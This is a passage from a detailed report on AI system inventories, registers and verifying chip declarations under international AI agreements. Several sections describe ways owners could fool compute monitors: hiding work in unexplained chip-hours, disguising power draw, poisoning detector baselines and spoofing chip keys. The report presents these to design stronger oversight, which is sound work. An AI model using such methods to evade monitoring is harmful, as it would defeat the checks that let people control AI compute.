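Since each source has different gaps, security teams combine several and reconcile them with the inventory. Suppose an inventory lists 40 deployments and the key log has 50 active keys, 35 of which match listed deployments. The team has to explain the 15 unmatched keys, which may belong to unlisted deployments or to systems with several keys. The five unmatched deployments may have been switched off, or may run on a local model that needs no key. Resolving these mismatches improves the inventory and shows the team what each source can be trusted for.

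Matching is much easier if a system has the same identifier in every record. A public registry already gives lasting names to some of the servers that provide tools to agents. These servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to things like databases and calendars. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of those with more than one version, half had changed their advertised description, software packages or network addresses between versions. In 370 cases, the server had moved to a different host under the same name. An inventory that recorded only names would miss these changes.

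A hash changes whenever somebody alters the file, so even a trivial update looks like a new model, and recognising the model again may require comparing the weights. An inventory entry therefore needs a lasting name to link the model's versions and a hash to identify the current one.

A registry can contain many invalid entries. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six MCP marketplaces and found only 8,401 valid projects. A security team that copied the marketplaces' lists into its own inventory would have made the inventory less accurate.

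### Estimating what every source missed

Reconciliation cannot find systems missing from every source, but under certain conditions a team can estimate their number. Suppose that list A contains a systems, list B contains b, and m are on both. If the lists are independent, list A should contain the same share of list B's systems as it does of all systems. If N is the total number of systems, then

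m/b = a/N, and therefore N = ab/m.

Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Public AI registers provide an example. Norway's national register had 179 entries, and a European catalogue called Public Sector Tech Watch had 65 for Norway. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, confirmed that 48 were on both. The estimate is

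179 × 65 / 48 ≈ 242.

The two lists together contain 196 different systems, so about 46 would be missing from both. Chance alone could move the estimate by about 30 in either direction.

For the Netherlands, the national register had 1,507 entries, the catalogue had 168 and only nine were on both. The same formula gives

1,507 × 168 / 9 ≈ 28,000,

or about 17 times as many systems as the two lists contain together. This is not credible as an estimate of hidden Dutch systems. The formula assumes that both lists sample the same population, and these two define and collect systems differently. About 91 percent of the entries in the Dutch register were systems in operation, while about 41 percent of the European catalogue's entries, across all countries, were pilots. When two lists mostly cover different things, they share few entries, and the formula mistakes this for a huge number of omissions.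 Such a small overlap also makes the result very sensitive to matching errors. One more confirmed match would lower it by about 2,800, and nine more would halve it.

The estimate can also be too low if both compilers mainly notice large, well-publicised projects, or if one copies from the other. The lists then share more entries than independent lists would, so the formula yields a small number of missing systems, even though many small ones may be absent from both. The Norwegian estimate of 242 could have this problem, so it is safer to treat it as a plausible count of the kind of system that both lists try to cover. Inside a company, the same calculation would work better with two unrelated sources, such as login records and a scan of laptops, and a single definition of what counts as a system.

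### Permission, purpose and concealment

Discovery inside a network requires access to records about what people do at work. In France, employers must tell employees about a monitoring tool before using it to collect data about them, and those with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council. Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to ignore the content of conversations, but they acknowledge that its hourly reports together show when each person uses an agent. A regulator could run such a program inside a private company only with the company's consent or a legal power to require access.

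Even with full access, the traces show that a model is being used but not what it is being used for. A log may show that a server in the personnel department calls a model 10,000 times a day. The model could be ranking job applicants, which the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, or correcting the spelling in job advertisements. Someone has to ask the owner which it is. A regulator can therefore use discovery to find out whom to question, but not to fill in the fields on which most of the legal duties depend.

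Discovery is weakest against people who hide their systems. Canale and Soulis did not design their detector to catch such people, and they accept that a determined person who controls a computer can defeat a program running on it. A company can partly compensate by combining records that different people control, since an engineer who can alter the logs on a laptop usually can't alter the company's bank statements. If the company itself is hiding a model, it controls all these records, so investigators need records held by others, such as its cloud providers and chip suppliers.

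## The case for declaring AI chips and checking the declaration

A company can hide a model on its own servers, but it has to get the chips from someone, so some researchers would start the inventory with the hardware. Owners or states would submit a *declaration* of the chips they hold to someone entitled to check it, and inspectors would compare it with the chips themselves. Most of this research concerns agreements between rival states. A government that wants to cheat can order its companies, cloud providers and chip designers to falsify their records together, so inspectors need evidence that none of them controls.

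### Why count chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for checking computing power before anything else. Training a leading model takes a great deal of it. The chips fill large buildings that outsiders can detect. Governments can keep chips from someone, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Inspectors can measure the amount of computing power. Few companies produce or own much of it, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

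Other parts of the supply chain are just as concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record every new chip before its buyer could hide it. Chips already sold would have to be declared when an agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that seven included a register of chip locations.

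The research group Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish which building it is in, and smugglers have reasons to hide both. Still, a list of chips can be checked against the total number the makers have sold. No such total exists for copies of model weights, because they don't come from a factory.

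A list of chips is inadequate as an AI inventory because it doesn't show what the chips are doing. The same hardware can run a chatbot, forecast the weather or train a forbidden model. A useful declaration therefore has to cover what the chips are used for, as well as their number and location.

### Four claims to check

The most detailed plan for checking such declarations comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, most of whom worked at the think tank RAND. Under their plan, owners would declare which large groups of chips they have and which models, data and code they ran on them. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Inspectors would then have to confirm four claims:

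- The declared work really took place as described.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No hidden data centres exist, and no large collections of chips scattered over smaller sites.

If all four are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. Suppose a state declares that 50,000 chips spent three months answering chatbot users. Inspectors could rerun random portions of the work on their own machines to see whether they get the same answers, and test the chatbot's model for dangerous abilities. They could check that the record of uses is complete by working out whether answering those users would have kept the chips busy for three months. They would also have to search for undeclared chips to check that the list of chips is complete.

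A state that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of exposing a false description, a 90 percent chance of noticing extra work and a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build a hidden data centre. The chance of catching it is then 30 percent, however good the other checks are. Baker and colleagues note that a state could instead split the forbidden work between a declared data centre and a hidden one, keeping each part too small to count as a violation. They suggest setting the threshold for each check at about half the amount that the agreement forbids.

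Proposals so far have focused on chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten found fewer measures for tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as forbidden models come to need less hardware.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each a source of evidence that could, if fully developed, support all four claims on its own.

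The chips themselves could keep records. A feature called *secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which result. No other layer would give inspectors such a direct view. But chip designers tend to put speed before security, and researchers keep breaking the protections they do build. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features of this kind, counting both its own and those of its competitor AMD. A flaw in the hardware usually stays for the life of the chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

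Inspectors could avoid relying on the chips by attaching *network taps*, separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Training produces different traffic from answering users, so a tap could reveal traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. Tapping every connection would be hard because the fastest ones run through hardware that manufacturers package with the chips and would have to redesign.

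Sensors outside the chips could measure electricity, heat or magnetic fields. Technicians can add these sensors to existing data centres, and the sensors don't read any data. But inspectors have to infer what the chips did from the measurements.

The remaining layers rely on people. Staff could report violations, inspectors could interview them about an agreed list of subjects, and national intelligence agencies could spy. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A hostile government might watch its engineers' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that companies send all relevant staff on regular visits of equal length to an office the inspectors control, so that nobody outside would know which visitor had reported something.

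States could use these human sources without waiting for new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A government could give the forbidden work to a small, loyal and closely watched team, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The six layers are also not fully independent. Taps and sensors both need a secure place where inspectors can analyse the results, and inspectors must be able to enter the data centre to check the equipment for tampering. A state that refused to let inspectors in would disable both at once, and would probably stop the interviews too.

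### Inspectors or secure chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares a low-tech and a high-tech way of confirming where declared chips are. In the low-tech version, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. In the high-tech version, each chip proves its approximate location remotely.

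Remote proof would remove the need for inspection visits, but it depends on a secret key inside each chip. A laboratory that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. The two researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. MIRI's *Summary* of their work concludes that inspections could begin almost immediately, but that current chips would not withstand a well-funded attacker.

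Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that inspectors with more access can often manage with less technology. An inspector who is allowed to open a server can check it directly instead of relying on secure chips to verify what it is. States therefore have to admit inspectors if they want an agreement before secure chips are ready.

The proposal is to track chips instead of looking for large data centres, because a developer can spread training over many sites. A state that had promised not to train large models might train one across ten sites with 5,000 chips each, and none of the sites would look unusual.

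If an agreement bans only large-scale training, inspectors may not need a full record of the chips' work. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text answers to users are small enough to pass through a slow connection, but chips training one large model have to exchange huge amounts of data, so the groups could not train it together efficiently. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the cables but would never see the code.

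### Adding up the work

*Compute accounting* means checking that the declared work of a group of AI chips adds up to the work the chips could have done. If the declared work fills almost all the available time, little time is left for a secret project.

Here is an illustration. A data centre declares 10,000 chips, which all run for 30 days. They provide

10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

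The owner shows what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of those hours. The other 300,000, or 4.2 percent, are missing. To see what someone could do with them, inspectors need to know how fast the chips work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. If the peak is 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40 percent, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The missing hours amount to about 4 × 10^23 operations. The table compares this data centre with a fleet of a million such chips that is missing the same percentage of its hours over 90 days.

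| | 10,000 chips for 30 days | 1 million chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours available | 7.2 million | 2.16 billion |
| Chip-hours explained | 6.9 million | 2.07 billion |
| Chip-hours missing | 300,000 | 90 million |
| Share missing | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Operations possible in the missing time | 4.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

At their monthly rates, the missing hours at the smaller data centre would take about 19 years to add up to California's threshold of 10^26 operations, while those in the larger fleet would pass it in three months.

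A fixed percentage therefore becomes more dangerous as the number of chips grows. To keep the missing work below 10^26 operations over 90 days, the owner of a million chips would have to explain all but 3.2 percent of the chips' time. If all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count worked at the speed in the example, the unexplained share worldwide would have to stay below about 0.16 percent. An agreement would do better to cap the number of missing operations and calculate the percentage from that. Like the thresholds for registering models, the cap would have to fall over time.

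Inspectors would treat a large gap in the recorded hours as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of cheating, because chips break down, jobs crash, and engineers forget to record tests. A developer also cannot always combine thousands of spare hours from different machines into one training run, though this becomes easier as methods for training across many sites improve.

### How well inspectors can measure the work

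Inspectors have to estimate how many chip-hours the declared work required, which the illustration treats as known, and their error can easily exceed 4.2 percent. Suppose an owner truthfully declares a training run of 2 × 10^24 operations. If inspectors assume 40 percent utilisation, they will accept that the run took 1.39 million chip-hours. If the owner's engineers have secretly reached 50 percent, the run needs only 1.11 million. The owner can use the remaining 280,000, a fifth of the total, for other work while inspectors count them as part of the declared run.

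Inspectors could assume 50 percent efficiency instead. An honest owner with less efficient software could not then account for a fifth of its chips' time. Baker and colleagues would still assume high efficiency, and would help honest owners achieve it. They report that developers commonly reach about 50 percent in training, but that efficiency across all kinds of work ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent.

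Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested Nvidia's A100 chips and found that power readings alone reveal little about how much work a chip does. Every operation uses electricity, but the amount depends on the numbers the chip is multiplying and the format in which it stores them. An owner can run the declared work on numbers that take little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. The researchers built pairs of runs, one honest and one cheating, that used the same total energy. In the most successful pair, the hidden operations amounted to 41 percent of what the chip could have done in the whole period.

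With several extra assumptions, Kimpson and colleagues could reduce the amount of hidden work that might escape notice to 5.9 percent of capacity. Inspectors would have to rerun the declared work and know the chip's clock speed throughout, which nobody can yet measure reliably from outside. The hidden work would also have to resemble one of two kinds the researchers had measured. Even then, the uncertainty would be larger than the gap in the illustration, and it applies to one chip under test, not a building full of chips.

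Sensors do better at recognising what kind of work a chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested whether owners could fool such methods by disguising their training. Researchers have since begun testing this. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a sensor clamped around a power cable recorded the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 chip. Without any examples of training, a program learned what the current looked like while the chip was idle or answering users, and raised an alarm at anything else. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

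Inspectors must first record what permitted work looks like, and an owner can exploit this. When Kimpson mixed some training into those recordings, the program could classify training as normal and fail to flag it. The experiment also used only one chip and a very small model. The results suggest that inspectors could tell whether a chip is doing something undeclared, which would help explain missing hours, but nobody has shown that this works across a data centre whose owner has studied the detector.

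In ordinary commerce, inspectors could use cloud providers' billing records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers apply the formula above to every customer and report the results twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Providers would have to share information with each other, since a customer could stay below a limit by splitting its work among several of them. The reporting could work where the provider has no reason to protect the customer, but a rival government could tell its providers what to report.

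### What a declaration gives away

States may refuse to declare their chips because an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose military targets. Records of what the chips did are even more sensitive because they can include model weights and training methods that cost billions of dollars to develop.

Baker and colleagues consider disclosing the locations a manageable problem, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. For the weights and methods, they want technology that lets inspectors check a claim without seeing the material behind it.

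One such technique is a *commitment*, which fixes the contents of a list without revealing them. It relies on hashes, the codes that show whether a file has changed. Suppose a state has 60,000 chips, with eight in each server. It writes one line for each of its 7,500 servers, giving the serial numbers, building and room. It then adds a long random number to each line, hashes the result, and publishes all 7,500 hashes. It could also combine them into a single hash for the whole list.

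Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the line. The random number stops anyone from guessing a line's contents, hashing the guess and looking for a match. A month later, the inspectors choose line 4,217. The state reveals that line and its random number, and the inspectors calculate the hash again. If it matches the published one, the state has not changed the line since it made the commitment. The inspectors then go to the room and look for the eight chips. They have learned the location of one server, and the other 7,499 lines remain secret.

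The state thus cannot rewrite its list after hearing where the inspectors want to go, but it can leave servers off the list from the start. To find omissions, inspectors could take a serial number from the manufacturer's delivery records and ask the state to open the line that contains it. If the state can't, the chip is undeclared.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying commitments to a data centre's traffic. A device on the cables to the outside world would calculate hashes of everything that passes, and the owner would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes, and the owner would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check that it came from declared work. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at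 least one. The device would not stop secret work inside the data centre, but it would make it hard to get the results out through the cables.

*Managed access* protects secrets during a visit by letting the owner control what inspectors see, as long as they can still check what they came to check. Suppose line 4,217 of the declaration lists a server with eight chips, in a room that also holds military servers. Before the visit, staff switch off the screens and cover the other racks. An escort leads the inspectors to the listed server, where they count the chips, compare the serial numbers and read the sealed power meter. They leave with the meter reading and a note that the eight chips were there.

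A state could hide undeclared chips in the covered racks, so the inspectors would need some other way to rule this out. They could measure how much electricity each covered rack uses, or choose one at random and have staff uncover only enough to show what kind of chips it holds. Managed access therefore requires the state and the inspectors to negotiate how much the inspectors can learn by indirect means, and a state with something to hide will claim that every rack is a military secret.

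Inspectors need more than a visit to check how a model was trained or what it can do. Baker and colleagues propose *trusted clusters*, small data centres that both sides guard. The owner brings in the model and controls everything that leaves the building, while the inspectors supply and secure the machines that run the tests. Ideally, the inspectors would learn only whether the model complies.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

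These techniques may not persuade states to allow inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an analysis for the defence website War on the Rocks, argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a possible treaty requiring the United States and China to announce any training run above a certain size. A technical secretariat run by both countries would receive narrow reports on how chips were used, compare them with chip inventories, and request managed access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

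The secretariat would check everything else against the inventory. But even brief reports could reveal more than a state intended. A series of them might show how often a laboratory runs large experiments. Records of broken chips could indicate how reliable a country's computing is in a crisis. The other side could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and keep them for years until better AI extracted more from them.

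Daley expects this to start a vicious circle. A state that fears spying shares less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. The circle is worse for AI because the same analysis that detects a forbidden training run also uncovers secrets in permitted ones.

Daley proposes that any monitoring system should have *filterability*, meaning that it separates the answer to the agreed question from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Experts from both sides would test how much each tool leaks before the governments argued over treaty terms. He accepts that this would only slow the circle, and that nobody knows whether filterability can be achieved against a determined state. He also assumes that both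 countries want a warning of what the other is doing, but a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign.

Daley supports this argument with the history of nuclear negotiations and does not measure how much chip reports would reveal. His warning applies more strongly to records of use than to a plain count of chips. With commitments, a state can disclose the list one line at a time, and the lines reveal nothing about experiments. But the compute account requires regular figures on how busy the chips were, which Daley expects an adversary to exploit. States might therefore accept a register of chips years before they accept an account of what the chips do. Until then, the register would limit secret projects only by making undeclared hardware harder to obtain.

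### What exists today

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the tools they reviewed needed years of research. Since then, researchers have built and tested some sensors, but the most ambitious tools are still designs.

| Tool | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Usable now if states grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now, with unknown reliability against a state |
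| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | In daily commercial use; regular reports to a government are a proposal |
| Secure processing on AI chips | On sale, but probably not safe from a state's attacks |
| Sensors that recognise undeclared work | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Power meters that limit hidden work | Laboratory measurements; weak without other evidence |
| Device that fingerprints a data centre's traffic | Published design |
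| Trusted clusters for rerunning declared work | Proposal |

Money is not the main obstacle to some of these verification methods. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration version of their device within months. Experts disagree far more about building verification into the chips themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

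An agreement signed this winter would therefore have to rely on inspectors counting chips, reading logs and talking to staff. The inspectors could confirm that the declared chips were in place and might notice a large secret project in a declared data centre. They could not produce an account accurate to within a few percent, and even a perfect account would miss a stolen model running on a few dozen chips.

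## The case against relying on a complete list

Because registration, discovery and chip declarations all leave gaps, sceptics conclude that governments and companies should stop relying on complete lists. Some object that a register can reassure the public while omitting the most harmful systems. Others think that a long list isn't worth maintaining, or that nobody can keep a complete list of models that anyone can copy. These objections need separate answers, because better management could make a register less misleading but would not stop people from copying models.

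### Registers that reassure without informing

In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of the algorithms they used. Within a month, the philosopher Luciano Floridi published an editorial praising the registers for presenting AI as an ordinary public utility. He argued that cities would use AI better simply because somebody might be watching. Cath and Jansen, who had both done fieldwork in the Netherlands, replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the registers gave the public very little to scrutinize.

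Helsinki's register listed five systems, mainly chatbots for city services. Amsterdam's listed three, for checking parked cars, sorting complaints about public spaces, and estimating which homes people were illegally renting to tourists. Neither city listed any system for policing or welfare, although these were the systems that worried Dutch campaigners most. A group of them had won a court case against a government program for detecting welfare fraud. In 2021 the Dutch government fell because the tax office, relying on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

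Each city decided for itself what to list. Amsterdam's parking entry left out the scanning cars that private companies drove through the same streets. Another entry described a crowd-monitoring experiment, but the register did not mention that the police were testing facial recognition in the same places. During 2021 the city took that entry off the register's home page, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why. They call this "ethics theater", comparing it to security measures that make people feel safe without protecting them. They also object that a city registers a system after deciding to use it, so registration does not address whether the city should use it.

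The usual reply is that a flawed list is better than none. This depends on how journalists and campaigners respond to the list. Suppose that without a register they would find a share s of the harmful systems. The register reveals a share r, but it also reassures some of them, so they find only a smaller share u of the rest. The register brings more harmful systems to light if

r + (1 - r)u > s.

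Suppose outsiders would find 20 percent of AI systems if there were no register, but only 10 percent of the unlisted systems once there is one. If the register lists 10 percent of all systems, the total found is 19 percent, slightly worse than with no register. If it lists 30 percent, the total is 37 percent. Amsterdam's register listed no policing or welfare systems, so any drop in outside scrutiny of those areas would have been a pure loss.

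Whether the reply is right therefore depends on how many of the harmful systems are on the list and how much less people look for the ones that aren't. Cath and Jansen have good evidence of omissions but none that scrutiny fell. They also accept that registers are "a part of the puzzle", provided that the law separately limits what governments may do with AI. The Dutch national register is now far larger than Amsterdam's was, but its size doesn't show whether it includes the sensitive systems.

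Keeping records can also change the behaviour they describe. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of employers who measure attendance by counting staff badge swipes at the office door. Some employees began swiping in and leaving soon after, and Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. An AI inventory could have a similar effect. If a "high-impact" label brings extra tests, staff have a reason to describe their system in a way that avoids the label.

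Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 thought the changes were positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who altered records in bulk to meet their targets and changed them back after the audit. An auditor who came on an agreed date would have found excellent record accuracy, but could not have inferred from it how accurate the records were during the rest of the year.

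The survey relied on what people remembered and chose to report, and it covered all kinds of records, not just inventories. It shows that evasion happens but not how much information organisations lose to it. Most respondents who noticed changes approved of them, so the results support designing records to resist manipulation more than abandoning records. An inventory that keeps every earlier version of an entry would expose changes that staff reverse after an audit. Das and colleagues recommend that governments document revisions to public inventories, explain every reclassification and distinguish between kinds of missing answer, which would let readers see some of what the list leaves out.

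### Listing only what matters

Other sceptics accept that lists can be useful but think most entries aren't worth the effort. US banks are the best example, because regulators have expected them to keep inventories of their models since 2011. These are mostly statistical models, such as ones that estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the original guidance after the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks had relied on models that badly underestimated their losses.

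The version published by the OCC (2011) asked each bank to put somebody in charge of a single firm-wide inventory. A variant of a model that needed its own tests got its own entry, linked to those of the other variants. The definition of a model was broad, and some dealers thought it could cover the Excel spreadsheets they used to rate customers, according to *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, an article on the trade website Risk.net.

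In April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, is much less demanding about inventories:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets above $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic, fixed rules, or generative and agentic AI |
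| Keeping an inventory | Banks should do so | "Common industry practice" |
| Models to list | In use, in development or recently retired | In use or in development |
| Contents of an entry | Suggested items include purpose, inputs, restrictions, last update and people responsible | Enough to understand the risks |
| Internal auditors' task | Includes assessing whether the inventory is accurate and complete | Assess whether risk management is rigorous and effective |

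The asset thresholds come from Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank just for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

The new guidance relies heavily on *materiality*, which combines a model's exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's results affect the bank's business, measured for example by the value of the loans it helps to price. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help it meet legal requirements generally count as riskier. A model that prices $20 billion of mortgages would be material because of its exposure. One that calculates a small figure for a regulator could be material because of its purpose. One that predicts queues at a branch would probably not be material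 on either count.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) had already called materiality "an important consideration", but also told banks to review every model at least once a year. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank that classifies a model as immaterial has to do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. Only something that falls outside the definition of a model is exempt altogether. The consultancy KPMG told banks that the new, narrower definition allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping".

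The case for keeping shorter records of minor systems is strong. Suppose a bank has 2,000 AI tools, of which 100 are material. A full record takes 20 hours a year to maintain, and a short entry giving the tool's name, owner and purpose takes half an hour. Full records for all 2,000 tools would take 40,000 hours a year. Full records for the material tools and short entries for the rest would take 2,950 hours, which is 93 percent less. Leaving the minor tools off the list would save only another 950 hours.

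Those 950 hours also let an auditor check the bank's judgement. If the bank has wrongly classified 2 percent of the 1,900 tools it calls minor, 38 material tools are getting too little attention. An auditor who examines 150 of the short entries at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Without the short entries, the auditor would have no list to sample from. The EU kept its duty to register supposedly minor systems for much the same reason.

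A bank also cannot judge the materiality of a tool it has not found. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether banks have an auditable inventory of every AI tool, including browser extensions and personal accounts that staff use on company devices. An employee who pastes a client's history into a free chatbot may create a serious risk, yet nobody has assessed the chatbot's materiality. Minor tools can also fail together. If 50 of them depend on one AI model, a fault in the model affects all 50, and the bank can add up that risk only if it has recorded what each tool depends on.

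A bank can't judge a system before finding it, but how much this matters depends on what share of serious failures starts in systems the bank had missed or classified as minor, how often minor systems become important, and how much it costs to find them. A bank could measure the first by recording, after every failure, whether the system was on its list and in which category. The illustration above leaves out the cost of finding the 1,900 minor tools, which would be low if most of them appear in a log of calls to AI models and high if staff have to interview every team.

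### The systems that change fastest

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or AI agents. In a footnote, the regulators explain that these are "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their existing risk management. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the technology is changing too quickly for any fixed framework and that regulators may still expect banks to govern it. But a bank that lists only the systems the guidance covers will omit those whose entries are likely to go out of date soonest.

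Bank supervisors soon began asking about these systems anyway. By June, examiners were questioning banks about their AI use during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use in September. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks.

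In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, how much they can do on their own and how closely people supervise them. It points out that a simple rule-based agent with permission to start transactions could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance excludes both from its definition of a model, the agent because it follows fixed rules and the drafting tool because it is generative AI. So a definition based on how software works is a poor guide to what a bank can safely leave off its list.

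The framework also brings back the idea of a full list, suggesting that a complete inventory may support good governance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) The inventory could link each system's permitted uses to its owner, origin, degree of autonomy and monitoring. None of this is binding, but the OCC was one of the three agencies that issued the April guidance, and within seven months it was recommending complete inventories for the systems that guidance had excluded.

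### Rules that work without a list

The most radical sceptics think even a perfectly run register would fail, because anyone can copy a published model without leaving a sales record. They would instead attach legal duties to harmful acts, the damage AI causes, or the few companies that hold the strongest models.

A ban on harmful acts works whether or not anybody has listed the model. If a criminal uses an AI voice to trick a pensioner into sending money, the police can investigate the fraud without a register of voice models. Someone who runs the same model at home for amusement harms nobody, and the state saves the cost of registering that copy. A bank can apply the same idea by requiring a person to approve every payment above $10,000, whichever program requests it. This protects the bank even from an agent nobody knew about, as long as the agent cannot bypass the approval step.

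Authorities usually enforce bans on harmful acts after the damage is done. That is tolerable for a fraud of a few thousand dollars, but not for an attack that kills many people. Supporters of registration can point out that a register gives some warning. Sceptics can answer that a would-be attacker will not register, so it would warn only about careless owners. Whether a register adds much to a ban therefore depends on how much serious harm comes from careless owners rather than malicious ones.

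Liability gives careless owners a reason to take precautions without telling the state what they run. Let D be the damage a system will cause unless its operator takes a precaution that costs C, and let q be the chance that the victim can prove who was responsible. An operator who cares only about money takes the precaution when

qD > C.

If the damage is €1 million and the precaution costs €100,000, q has to be above 10 percent for the operator to take the precaution. At 5 percent the operator expects to pay only €50,000, so it does nothing. The calculation also assumes that the operator can pay. American Banker's article on unanswered questions reports that insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from standard liability policies since January 2026, and that suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. Courts are placing liability on the organisations that use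 the AI, so a victim may have a good case against a small company with no insurance and little money.

Chappidi and colleagues note that records can help determine liability when harm occurs. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that software made the decision, let alone which version of which model. But the employer can keep the necessary log and hand it over when a court asks, so the applicant does not need a national register. A central register is more useful when the victim cannot tell whom to sue, such as after dealing with an anonymous AI agent.

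Liability for their systems' mistakes gives companies a reason to find out what they are running, but also a reason not to record anything that would help a claimant. Courts could discourage such omissions by presuming that an operator with no records was at fault. Liability does need a record of who ran what, but that supports a duty to keep logs more than it supports a complete public list. Whether logs would be enough depends on how often victims can identify the operator, and on whether operators facing lawsuits keep better records or fewer.

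The remaining option is to regulate the few companies that hold the strongest models, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. A government could keep a short list of these companies and require them to protect their weights, test their models and control who uses them. Each company would still need an exact inventory of its own copies, because it cannot protect copies it has lost track of. That inventory would be short, and the company would have a commercial reason to keep it accurate, since a thief could use stolen weights to compete with it.

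These controls stop working once someone steals the weights or another developer publishes an equally capable model. If open-weight models reach a given level of ability a year after the leading companies do, rules for those companies delay public access to it by at most a year. That could be long enough to prepare defences against some dangers, such as software flaws that the new models can find, but it is probably too short for others. The controls' value therefore depends on how long the lead lasts, how well the companies protect their weights, and what governments do with the extra time.

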